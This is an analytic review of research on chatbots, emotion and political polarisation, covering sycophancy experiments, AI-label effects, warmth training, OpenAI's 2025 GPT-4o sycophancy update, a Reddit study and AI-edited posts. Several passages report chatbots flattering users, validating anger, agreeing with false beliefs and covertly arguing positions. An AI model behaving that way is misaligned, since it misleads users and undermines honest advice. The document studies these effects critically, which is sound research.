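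People noticed bias mainly when it was against them. They saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, and they preferred to use the sycophantic ones. Perceived bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. The chatbot was less persuasive when the researchers first told people it was biased against their side. The chatbots most likely to moderate opinions may therefore be the ones people trust least and are least likely to choose.

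### Why agreeable advice can still narrow a gap

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between users with opposing views by about a fifth, even though it favoured each user's initial leaning. People who initially leaned towards the higher option in a task moved down by 0.11 standard deviations, and those who leaned towards the lower option moved up by 0.10.

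Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that the chatbot would make people's choices diverge. Estimates for 25 of the 30 tasks instead pointed towards convergence, but many of the individual effects were not statistically significant. The tasks covered support for a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation, although most were about money, risk or cooperation rather than party politics.

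Their explanation, that users expect some flattery and correct for it, is easy to work through with an invented version of their model. Two users start with opposed opinions of +1 and −1, and the evidence available to the chatbot supports 0. The chatbot slants its answer towards each user by an amount $s$, so one hears $+s$ and the other $-s$. Each user expects a slant of $\hat{s}$, subtracts it, and moves a fraction $k$ of the way towards the corrected answer. The first user ends at

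$$1+k(s-\hat{s}-1)$$

and the second at the same distance below zero. The gap between them was 2 and becomes

$$2\,[\,1-k(1-e)\,],\qquad e=s-\hat{s}$$

where $e$ is the slant that the users did not expect. If $k$ is 0.2 and they correctly anticipate the slant, the gap falls from 2 to 1.6, however sycophantic the chatbot is. If the unexpected slant is 0.5, the gap falls only to 1.8. At 1 it stays at 2, and at 1.5 it grows to 2.2. A chatbot that is less sycophantic than people expect brings them closer still.

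The example also shows the difference between a common shift and polarisation. If the evidence supported +0.5 instead of 0, both users would end up 0.1 higher, and the gap between them would be the same. The shared evidence determines where the pair moves, but whether the users move together or apart depends on unexpected flattery.

The more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment left the gap almost unchanged and raised the share of arguments supporting the user's leaning from 62% to 77%. In the invented version, that result would correspond to an unexpected slant almost as large as the user's initial leaning.

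The gap was more closely linked to supporting arguments than to flattery, which is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' third experiment. An ordinary chatbot did not drive people apart in either study. Chatbots told to agree more made attitudes more extreme in Rathje and colleagues' experiments but did not make choices diverge in Conlon and Schwardmann's. This may be because people accept one-sided support more easily for a long-held view on guns or abortion than for a decision they have just encountered, but neither study tested this explanation.

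Users do not necessarily prefer ever more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with the finding of Rathje and colleagues, whose study compared agreement with disagreement rather than with even more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average, but sycophancy had not increased significantly since 2024.

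### Effects on later conversations and hostility

Talking to a chatbot can affect people's opinions differently from their behaviour towards others. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 participants prepare for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that opposed their views, reinforced them or stayed balanced. The participants then discussed the same issue with another person by text.

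People who had talked to the opposing chatbot changed their opinions more but trusted it less. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot used more agreeable expressions with their human partner, so that chatbot may have made the later discussion more courteous. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people, so the experiment gives only a rough idea of these effects. It also had no group that prepared without a chatbot. More agreeable wording does not necessarily mean that people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them.

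Agreement can have the opposite effect when the user is already in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. Iyer reports that participants also became more convinced they were in the right, and that the chatbots' replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

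The study involved personal disputes and did not measure affective polarisation, but it does suggest how a friendly chatbot could sustain hostility. A user who calls a political opponent stupid might receive sympathy for their frustration and hear nothing about why the opponent disagrees. The study compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one, so it does not establish that people would have been more forgiving without a chatbot.

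Chatbots can also be designed to reduce conflict. Song and colleagues describe earlier systems that moderated the tone of discussions, helped quieter participants contribute, or offered evidence-based prompts during political conversations to reduce tension. Calmer discussions are useful, but they may not lastingly reduce people's dislike of the other party. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to survey people about their feelings towards the other party before the discussion and again some time afterwards, as the feed experiments did.

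### The missing test of emotional tone

The opinion model's central assumption is that expressed emotion itself strengthens people's existing leanings. A direct test would have chatbots make the same political claims in different emotional tones, but none of these experiments did this. Storytelling, validation and instructions to avoid facts all changed the content of the conversation. The experiment that steered a chatbot from cold to warm randomised its manner, but its results on mood do not establish an effect on political opinion.

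Researchers could test the assumption by having a chatbot tell every participant that closing the library would save £200,000 a year and leave 3,000 regular users without a branch. Three versions of the chatbot would make the same claims in the same order, one neutrally, one angrily and one cheerfully. Researchers would measure each participant's opinion beforehand, and both mood and opinion afterwards.

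Schweitzer and colleagues' model, applied to such a chat, predicts that the angry and cheerful versions would both push supporters and opponents further apart than the neutral version would. If anger instead moved everyone towards the same side, it would change the average opinion without necessarily polarising the group. If only the claims mattered, all three versions would have the same effect.

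## How does a chatbot differ from a human peer?

The agents in Schweitzer and colleagues' model represent people. They write when they are worked up, calm down after writing, respond to one another's moods and drift towards one opinion or another. A chatbot does little of this, so modelling one as an ordinary participant would give misleading predictions. Some of the differences make a chatbot a stronger emotional influence than a person, and others make it a weaker one.

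### Replies without arousal

In the model, emotional talk can die out because calm agents stop writing. If everyone fell silent, an emotional field of 1.1 would take about 1.1 units of time to drop below 0.5, the level needed for strong moods to last. That is about a minute and a half if a unit is 80 seconds, as estimated earlier.

A chatbot answers every message, even in a calm exchange. A mildly annoyed user gets a reply from it when an equally calm friend would not answer, which should make moods last longer in quiet periods. In heated periods, a chatbot adds less to an outburst than a human peer does, because a strong field makes human agents write more often, while a chatbot in a private chat usually writes one reply per message.

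The model also resets an agent's arousal to zero after each message. In a field of 2, and without noise, an agent with a middling threshold of 0.6 must then wait about four units of time, or five and a half minutes, before it can write again. A chatbot needs no such pause, however many replies it has written. A private chat can therefore go on longer than an argument between two people, but the user's own writing still limits it, since writing calmed highly aroused people in Garcia and colleagues' experiments.

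### A tone that starts afresh

People carry their moods from one conversation to the next. Someone who has just been insulted in one thread may be short-tempered in another. A chatbot's tone can change during a conversation, but a new conversation normally starts from the same default tone, even if thousands of other users have just insulted it.

Separate users have only the pull of this default tone in common. In the earlier illustration of private chats, everyone ended up in the same mood when that pull was strong enough.

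The influence of a chatbot's default tone may weaken in long conversations. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models drifted significantly from their assigned personas within about eight turns. Heffner and colleagues' GPT-4 conversations were short, so their results may overstate how well a default tone persists.

### Do people take a chatbot's emotion at face value?

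In the model, an angry message has the same effect whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, but people often respond less to the same words when they think a machine wrote them.

*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they learned a reply came from AI. According to the summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), the two kinds of reply did equally well when the researchers labelled both truthfully, so the AI's better wording roughly made up for the label.

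Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people respond differently to a reply when they are told a human wrote it. In nine studies, 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received a reply labelled as written by either a human or an AI. AI wrote all the replies. People rated the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and those replies produced more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, the kind most relevant to contagion.

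*Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2023) examines cheerfulness rather than sympathy, in customer service. In three laboratory experiments, positive emotion improved customers' evaluations of the service less when it came from an AI agent than from a human employee. Han, Yin and Zhang attribute this to expectations, since a customer may catch the cheerfulness but also find it out of place in a machine. These evaluations don't measure mood, so a customer could leave happier and still rate the service poorly.

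Knowing that a partner is an AI usually reduces the closeness people feel but doesn't eliminate it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 German students exchange answers to personal questions with a partner. Either a person or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. Among students who discussed emotional subjects with the AI, closeness rose by 1.33 steps on a nine-step scale if they thought the partner was human and by 1.02 steps, about 77% as much, if they knew it was an AI. The label's true effect may be larger, because it could already have affected the students' ratings before the main conversation began.

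As a rough illustration, suppose the same discount applied to the strength of a bot's messages in the opinion model. The single positive bot discussed earlier would produce a field of 0.66 instead of 0.86, and cheerful agents would settle at a valence of about +0.49 instead of +0.65. The discount would have to exceed 42% to bring the field below the threshold for lasting moods. Closeness and mood are different, but the calculation shows a modest discount would not necessarily remove the effect.

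### When the label helps

Knowing that a partner is a machine can also make people more comfortable. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on support after minor upsets, such as a rude remark. People worried less about being judged when the support came from AI, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from AI, so it exceeded their expectations more than human supporters did, which made them think its support was more effective.

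These findings are compatible with the discount because the studies asked different questions. People can find a chatbot's reply less caring than the same words from a person, yet easier to accept because the chatbot won't gossip about them. In the model, less fear of judgement would lower a user's threshold for expressing emotion. However, Kleinert and colleagues found that students wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI. People may be more willing to confide in a chatbot but put less effort into the conversation.

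People can also choose whom to approach, but most experiments don't let them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports the preference its title describes. If people take their strongest feelings to friends when they can, experiments that assign them a chatbot will overstate its emotional influence.

The AI label matters most in the private channel, where users normally know that they are talking to a machine. It doesn't weaken the effect of undisclosed accounts in a shared feed. In the drafting channel, the effect depends on whether the reader suspects that AI was involved. Rubin and colleagues found that supposedly human replies seemed less empathic to readers who believed AI had helped to write them. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) reports that advice credited to a human with AI help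 seemed no more empathic than advice credited to AI alone. An angry letter that a chatbot sharpened may therefore have its full effect only while the reader doesn't know about the chatbot.

### Does the discount fade with regular use?

The discount did not disappear as chatbots improved and became more familiar. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) repeated one of the labelling experiments in December 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-4. The gap in perceived empathy was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original. The larger gap is not evidence that the discount has grown, because the replication had only 272 participants (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 0.7) and they were considerably older than the original ones.

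Comparing studies from different years cannot show how individuals change. Raveendhran and Foulk caution that people's expectations may shift as they gain experience with AI support. Higher expectations would make a chatbot's empathy less of a pleasant surprise.

In the first session of a month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale of 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points, partly because people had come to like the cold versions more. Their arousal after conversations also declined over the month, whichever version they used. Both changes suggest that people respond less to a warm tone as they get used to it.

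People who used the warm versions also rated the chatbot 14 points higher on a scale from tool to friend, and were somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious. If people discount a chatbot's emotion because they think nothing lies behind it, this change in belief could make them discount it less, even as the novelty of the tone wears off. Kirk and colleagues did not have participants talk to a supposed human for comparison, so their trial can't separate these two effects. Researchers could separate them by giving regular users the same messages, labelled as human or AI, at the start and end of a month.

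### What training does to tone

A chatbot's manner comes largely from training, whereas a person's comes from temperament, upbringing and the day's events. A company first trains a language model to predict text written in every tone from condolence to abuse, then trains it further on examples of good replies or on people's ratings of its replies. This second stage makes some tones much more likely than others. The resulting chatbot can be friendlier than a person would be in the same situation. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek a relationship with the user rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

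Training a chatbot to be warm may also change what it tells people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, aiming to keep the same content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared each warm model with its original on factual questions, medical questions, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

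Training models to be warmer raised their error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", and 12.1 when they also expressed emotion. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warm style caused the extra errors.

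They offer a plausible explanation based on the text that models learn from. When people try to be kind, they often soften hard truths and avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns friendly phrases may also learn the accommodating behaviour that tends to come with them.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on 15,870 similar conversations, keeping the original tone of the replies, and reliability fell about as much as it did after training on warm versions. They attribute the decline to the mismatch between casual, multi-turn conversations and the short factual tests. This fits their results but does not explain why the models trained on cold replies in the earlier study stayed accurate.

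Their sycophancy test could also hardly have detected an increase, because the three models resisted agreeing with the user in only about 4–6% of cases before any further training. They ran a more informative test of whether a model under pressure stayed honest about what it had otherwise indicated was true. This time, the training examples resembled the tests and had either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task, such as a firm one for resisting false claims.

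| Model | Honest before training | After warm training | After training with a suitable tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

In all three models, replies that were warm in every situation did worse than replies that varied in tone. The replies may also have differed in content, so the comparison does not prove that warmth caused the worse results, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that only the mismatch matters.

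The link between warmth and agreement also varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), researchers had 13 models play characters who varied in agreeableness. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. In GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, they were less sycophantic.

Where the link does hold, a company that trains its chatbot to be warmer may also make it agree more, an effect the opinion model leaves out. Warmth training could therefore unintentionally move a real chatbot towards the cheerful, agreeable combination that pushed users' opinions apart in the earlier illustration.

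### One update, millions of conversations

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the model had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. It partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

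ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users early that year, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. No human peer could change how they talk to so many people in one weekend. Even a celebrity or broadcaster sends everyone the same message, whereas the update changed how ChatGPT responded to whatever each person said.

The opinion model gives each agent its own random fluctuations, which largely cancel out in a big group. If 10,000 people's moods vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average varies by only about 0.01. If a change to a chatbot they all use lifts everyone's mood by 0.1, the average rises by 0.1, ten times as much, no matter how many users there are.

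An increase in a chatbot's agreement with its users is harder to spot because it can push people in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged. In the earlier illustration, reversing the increase would eventually return everyone to neutral, but real people might by then have found friends or news sources that supported their new views. It is unknown how the three days in April affected users' political opinions.

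### Belonging to a camp

The model's agents hold opinions and so end up in one camp or the other. A chatbot has no vote, neighbours or party loyalty, though it may have a political slant. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues report that most larger language models lean slightly left on average, and that the same model can lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. They also report that people tend to see chatbots as neutral or objective.

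A chatbot that seems neutral could affect the emotions of more people. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT was less persuasive when it looked biased. Someone who would dismiss a political opponent's alarm about a new law might accept the same alarm from a program that seems impartial. If the chatbot expressed that alarm to everyone, it would push both sides towards the same mood.

A sycophantic chatbot can seem like an ally to each user, even those who disagree with each other. A human peer would struggle to do this in a group, because people on opposite sides would eventually compare what the peer had told them. Chatbot users have less reason to compare answers, since each may assume that the chatbot tells everyone the same thing.

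### A small number of emotional users

Every agent in the model reads the same emotional field, but emotional use of chatbots is much more uneven. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automated classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. It then ranked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode by how often each cue appeared. For most cues, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in few or none of their conversations, often fewer than 1%. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and for a few people in more than half of their conversations.

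These figures describe people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, mostly in English, in late 2024 and early 2025. In a separate sample, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text, so typical users probably have even fewer emotional conversations. In a survey of the 2,028 British adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 4% did so daily.

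Uneven exposure matters because the model has a threshold. The table compares equal and unequal exposure for 100 people, using the published values and assuming the messages match each person's existing mood.

| Average field | How it is shared out | People with a lasting strong mood | Strength of that mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 each | 0 | – |
| 0.30 | 2.1 for ten people, 0.1 for the rest | 10 | 0.87 |
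| 0.86 | 0.86 each | 100 | 0.65 |
| 0.86 | 7.7 for ten people, 0.1 for the rest | 10 | 0.97 |

When average exposure is low, concentrating it in a small group gives those people strong moods that nobody would have if exposure were equal. A forecast based on the average would miss them. When average exposure is high, concentrating it spares most people those moods, so the same kind of forecast would be wrong about nearly everyone.

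If only a small minority often has emotional chats, those chats alone are therefore unlikely to split the public into two large camps. That minority could still affect others by posting, campaigning or arguing with friends, and its influence would depend on how much they write and who reads it. The OpenAI and MIT researchers did not measure this influence. They found that most heavy users' emotional cues stayed level or declined over time, while a small group's increased. They could not tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the increase.

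## Has political discussion moved apart since people began using chatbots?

A short experiment can show how a chatbot affects the person using it, but not whether public debate has changed since millions of people began using chatbots. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit and concluded that after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, liberals and conservatives moved further apart but became more polite.

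### The Reddit comparison

The study covers 6.9 million posts and comments by about 334,000 people on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Wang and colleagues measured how political language there changed from September–November 2022 to December 2022–February 2023. Because such language may change with the seasons, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier, before ChatGPT existed.

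The researchers scored each comment's slant from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by looking for phrases that one party used more than the other in Congress in 2021. For example, "gun violence" counts as liberal and "gas prices" as conservative. They then sorted commenters into liberal, neutral and conservative groups by the average slant of their comments between 1 June and 1 December 2021.

Compared with the year before, liberal authors' comments became 0.0030 points more liberal and conservative authors' comments 0.0026 points more conservative. Neutral authors' comments hardly changed. Wang and colleagues equate this with moving a median author into the most extreme 30% of their own side. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but their comparison makes it sound larger because at least half of all comments score exactly 0, so a tiny change is enough to move past many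 of them.

The toxicity score is a program's prediction of the share of readers who would call a comment toxic. The hostility score measures how close a comment's words are in meaning to "hate". Hostility fell by about 0.004 points (roughly 0.03 standard deviations) and toxicity by about 0.002 points (roughly 0.006 standard deviations). In the main analysis, the fall in toxicity was significant only at the 10% level.

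### Did the two sides really move apart?

Wang and colleagues checked their result by pretending that ChatGPT had been released on earlier dates. When they used the date of the midterm election, three weeks before the release, they found shifts of less than 0.001. When they moved the release back by six months or a year, they found shifts about as large as the one at the actual release, but in the opposite direction. They take this as evidence that the forum was not already polarising, but a method that works should find almost no shift on a date when nothing happened.

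The change in each group's slant in each period can be calculated from the published estimates. Negative numbers mean a move in the liberal direction.

| Change | Relation to the months used to sort authors | Liberal authors | Conservative authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 to winter 2020–21 | both outside | −0.0003 | −0.0001 |
| Spring to summer 2021 | enters them | −0.0033 | +0.0018 |
| Autumn 2021 to winter 2021–22 | leaves them | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
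| Spring to summer 2022 | both outside | +0.0003 | −0.0002 |
| Autumn 2022 to winter 2022–23 (ChatGPT released) | both outside | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |

Neither side moved much when ChatGPT appeared. The reported polarisation comes almost entirely from the comparison year, 2021, when both sides drifted towards neutral. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured a departure from that drift and not an absolute movement apart, but they treat the drift as seasonal, even though it did not occur the winter before.

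Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, explains the table better. Suppose someone wrote five comments in autumn 2021 and one happened to mention gun violence. The study would class that person as liberal, and their later comments would probably look more neutral even if their views never changed. Commenters should therefore seem most partisan during the months used to sort them, as they do in the table.

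This would also explain why the effect was about four times as large among less active authors, whose averages rest on fewer comments, and largest among those who started with the most extreme averages. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger effect among less active authors to heavier use of ChatGPT by this group, whose comments became longer and more predictable than the year before. The sorting period ended almost exactly a year before ChatGPT's release, so the artefact would also produce a sudden break at the release date. Sorting authors by comments written before both seasons would show how much of the effect remains.

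The slant scores are also the same for someone who quotes a phrase to mock it and someone who means it, and a talkative conservative may never use the phrases politicians use in Congress. Wang and colleagues found positive correlations between their scores and seven machine-learning classifiers, but each classifier explained less than 0.1% of the variation in slant.

The fall in hostility doesn't depend on sorting authors by slant, and it did happen in the season when ChatGPT was released. But the midterm campaign ended in November 2022, and people may have calmed down afterwards. The tests with false release dates covered only slant, not civility, so they don't rule this out. Hostility also fell in comments that the study classed as human-written, and it fell more among active authors, who showed fewer signs of using AI. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed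 the forum's norms, but people calming down after the election would produce much the same pattern.

### Echoing the post without catching its emotion

The proposed explanation for the split is that ChatGPT is sycophantic towards whoever wrote a post, so when someone asks it to help answer, the reply leans towards the post's position. This strengthens the shared view if both people are on the same side and softens the disagreement if they are on opposite sides. Wang and colleagues found that replies with signs of AI assistance moved further towards the post's side than other replies did, and that the strengthening of shared views outweighed the softening of disagreements.

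This can polarise a forum only if the AI pushes replies to allies beyond the view both users already share, rather than just averaging their opinions. If it raises supporters' replies to allies (80% of their replies) by one point and lowers their replies to opponents (20%) by one point, their average reply rises by 0.6 points.

Regression to the mean can't easily explain this result, because it would make replies to allies more neutral. But nobody knows which replies involved AI. Wang and colleagues inferred AI use from comment length, passive verbs, how predictable the text was to the older language model GPT-2, and a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being human, although most of the comments predate ChatGPT. The study then labelled the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as AI-assisted.

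Those comments were also longer, so they had more room for political phrases and for repeating the post's language. Comparing them with the same kinds of comments from 2021 would be useful, because if the older comments echoed posts just as strongly, AI could not be the reason.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model to score comments for anger, fear, surprise and sadness, and found no notable link between any of the four and ChatGPT's release or AI use. This is a problem for an explanation based on emotional contagion. In Schweitzer and colleagues' model, opinions split because people express more emotion, but here the supposed split came with no more anger and slightly less hostility. Something like agreement must therefore have caused the split, unless it was an artefact.

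The emotion scores measure how emotional the average comment is, but the emotional field in the model adds up the emotion in all the comments. After ChatGPT's release, active authors wrote about two fewer comments per month, compared with about five fewer in the same months a year earlier. Total emotion in the forum could therefore have been higher than expected even though the average comment was no more emotional.

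### When AI changes what others read

The drafting channel needs a model in which people respond to one another's edited words. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, provide one. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person updates theirs according to

$$x_i(t+1)=\lambda_i x_i(0)+(1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,f\big(x_j(t)\big)$$

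Here $x_i(0)$ is the person's original opinion, $\lambda_i$ is how stubbornly they hold on to it, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight they give to person $j$. The function $f$ turns person $j$'s opinion into the one others see after the AI edits the message. Without the AI, $f(x)=x$, and the rule is the averaging model with stubbornness added.

Tsirtsis and colleagues analyse the simplest kind of editing, a pull towards a fixed position $\nu$:

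$$f(x)=mx+(1-m)\nu$$

Suppose $m=0.8$ and $\nu=0.8$, so the AI moves every message a fifth of the way towards 0.8. A town has two equal camps, whose opinions on closing the library start at 0.2 and 0.6. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3 and gives 90% of their attention to their own camp.

| | First camp | Second camp | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Final opinions without AI | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
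| Final opinions with AI | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

A single round of editing would raise the average message by 0.08, but the average opinion ends up 0.13 higher because people pass on opinions that earlier edits have already shifted. This kind of editing moves the whole town in one direction and leaves the two camps closer together than they would be without the AI.

To see whether real models edit this way, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked them to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the meaning. The models still tended to shift the texts in a consistent direction, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Google's Gemma 3 12B made the improved posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. However, classifiers judged the shifts, and no human author decided whether to accept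 the edits.

The researchers then estimated $f$ from Gemma's edits and simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. When 60% of users edited their posts with Gemma, the final shift in average opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times as large as the shift from a single round of editing. The opinions and the rule for changing them were not real, so the 8.9 figure is a possible result of the simulation, not a measurement of what has happened on Twitter.

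A platform can also choose which side its chatbot favours. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced X's "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to other people's posts, and tested it on 78 posts about abortion. Grok's claims supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by about 24 percentage points. X's instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives" accounted for most of the difference. Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

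### Bolder opinions with less anger

People accept AI edits that change how they come across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from each writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit it. Writers changed only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

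| How the writer seemed, from 0 to 100 | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Angry | −3.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |

This is the pattern Wang and colleagues describe on Reddit, and in this case there is no doubt about who used AI. The change is in how writers appear rather than what they believe, so a forum could look more divided after its members began using AI even if nobody had changed their mind.

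How a writer comes across can still affect readers. In a follow-up with 7,996 people, AI-written paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further towards the writer's position than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and was not significant where the AI had changed this only a little.

Exaggeration keeps the two camps further apart, which is the opposite of what a pull towards one position does. Suppose the AI moves each opinion 20% further from the midpoint, so that $f(x)=0.5+1.2(x-0.5)$, and the camps start at 0.3 and 0.7. With the same stubbornness and attention as before, the final gap between them is 0.37, instead of 0.27 without AI. Editing could therefore slow the convergence of two camps while making their messages less angry. The 20% figure is invented, and readers' ratings of extremity do not translate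 directly into it.

Writers mostly disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it did not make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Picking the AI draft closest to the writer's own position, out of several, cut the exaggeration by about half. But it also made writers less likely to prefer the AI version, partly because they came across as less confident and clear in it.

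### How often chatbots discuss politics

A chatbot has few chances to change political views if people seldom discuss politics with it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public datasets and found political content in 3.9% of them. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would have a political one about every two and a half weeks. Most users in the political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated opinions.

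After news organisations called the 2024 US presidential election, American users took sides more often, used more emotional language and expressed more extreme views. Comparable conversations in other countries did not change. So emotional language and extreme views can increase together in private chats, but in this case an event outside the chats increased both.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument about the policy moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

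Forty percent of the users who were supposed to receive the arguments never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded, so the arguments' rarity did not fully explain why they weren't more persuasive. The chatbot usually mentioned the policy only briefly, in the middle of a conversation about something else.

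The experiment tested disagreement, not sycophancy. Every group used a chatbot, so it can't show how chatbot users differ from non-users. But a chatbot that flattered people's political views would also have few political conversations in which to do so, except with the small number of users who often raise politics.

### Towards the centre or towards the user?

Some evidence suggests that chatbots make political views more moderate. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch's March 2026 analysis in the Financial Times, found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards experts' views. Grok pulled people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left. This moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew the user's politics and when he accounted for differences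 in which platforms each party's supporters use.

However, the people in the analysis were simulated. According to Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, each chatbot discussed 61 topics with simulated users, half of whom had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Brockers and colleagues found that language-model agents tend to drift towards the model's default position whatever opinion they start with, so a simulated hardliner may be much easier to moderate than a real one. The commentary site UnHerd (2026) also called the analysis methodologically questionable.

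Other evidence suggests that chatbots tell each side what it wants to hear. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) audited ChatGPT by giving it statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters, then asking it eight questions on other subjects. ChatGPT's answers varied with the politics it had inferred. Without these statements, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. ChatGPT therefore both had a built-in position and adapted to the user, the two opposing tendencies in the earlier illustration of private chats.

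Laboratory studies of sycophancy are similarly divided. An ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between users in one experiment, while chatbots told to agree widened it in another. An audit cannot settle the question because it measures what chatbots write, not what people come to believe.

### Who chooses to use a chatbot

The obvious way to find out is to compare the views of regular chatbot users with those of similar people who don't use chatbots. No published panel study seems to have followed both groups over time to do this. A single survey would be hard to interpret because the two groups already differed before anyone in them used a chatbot.

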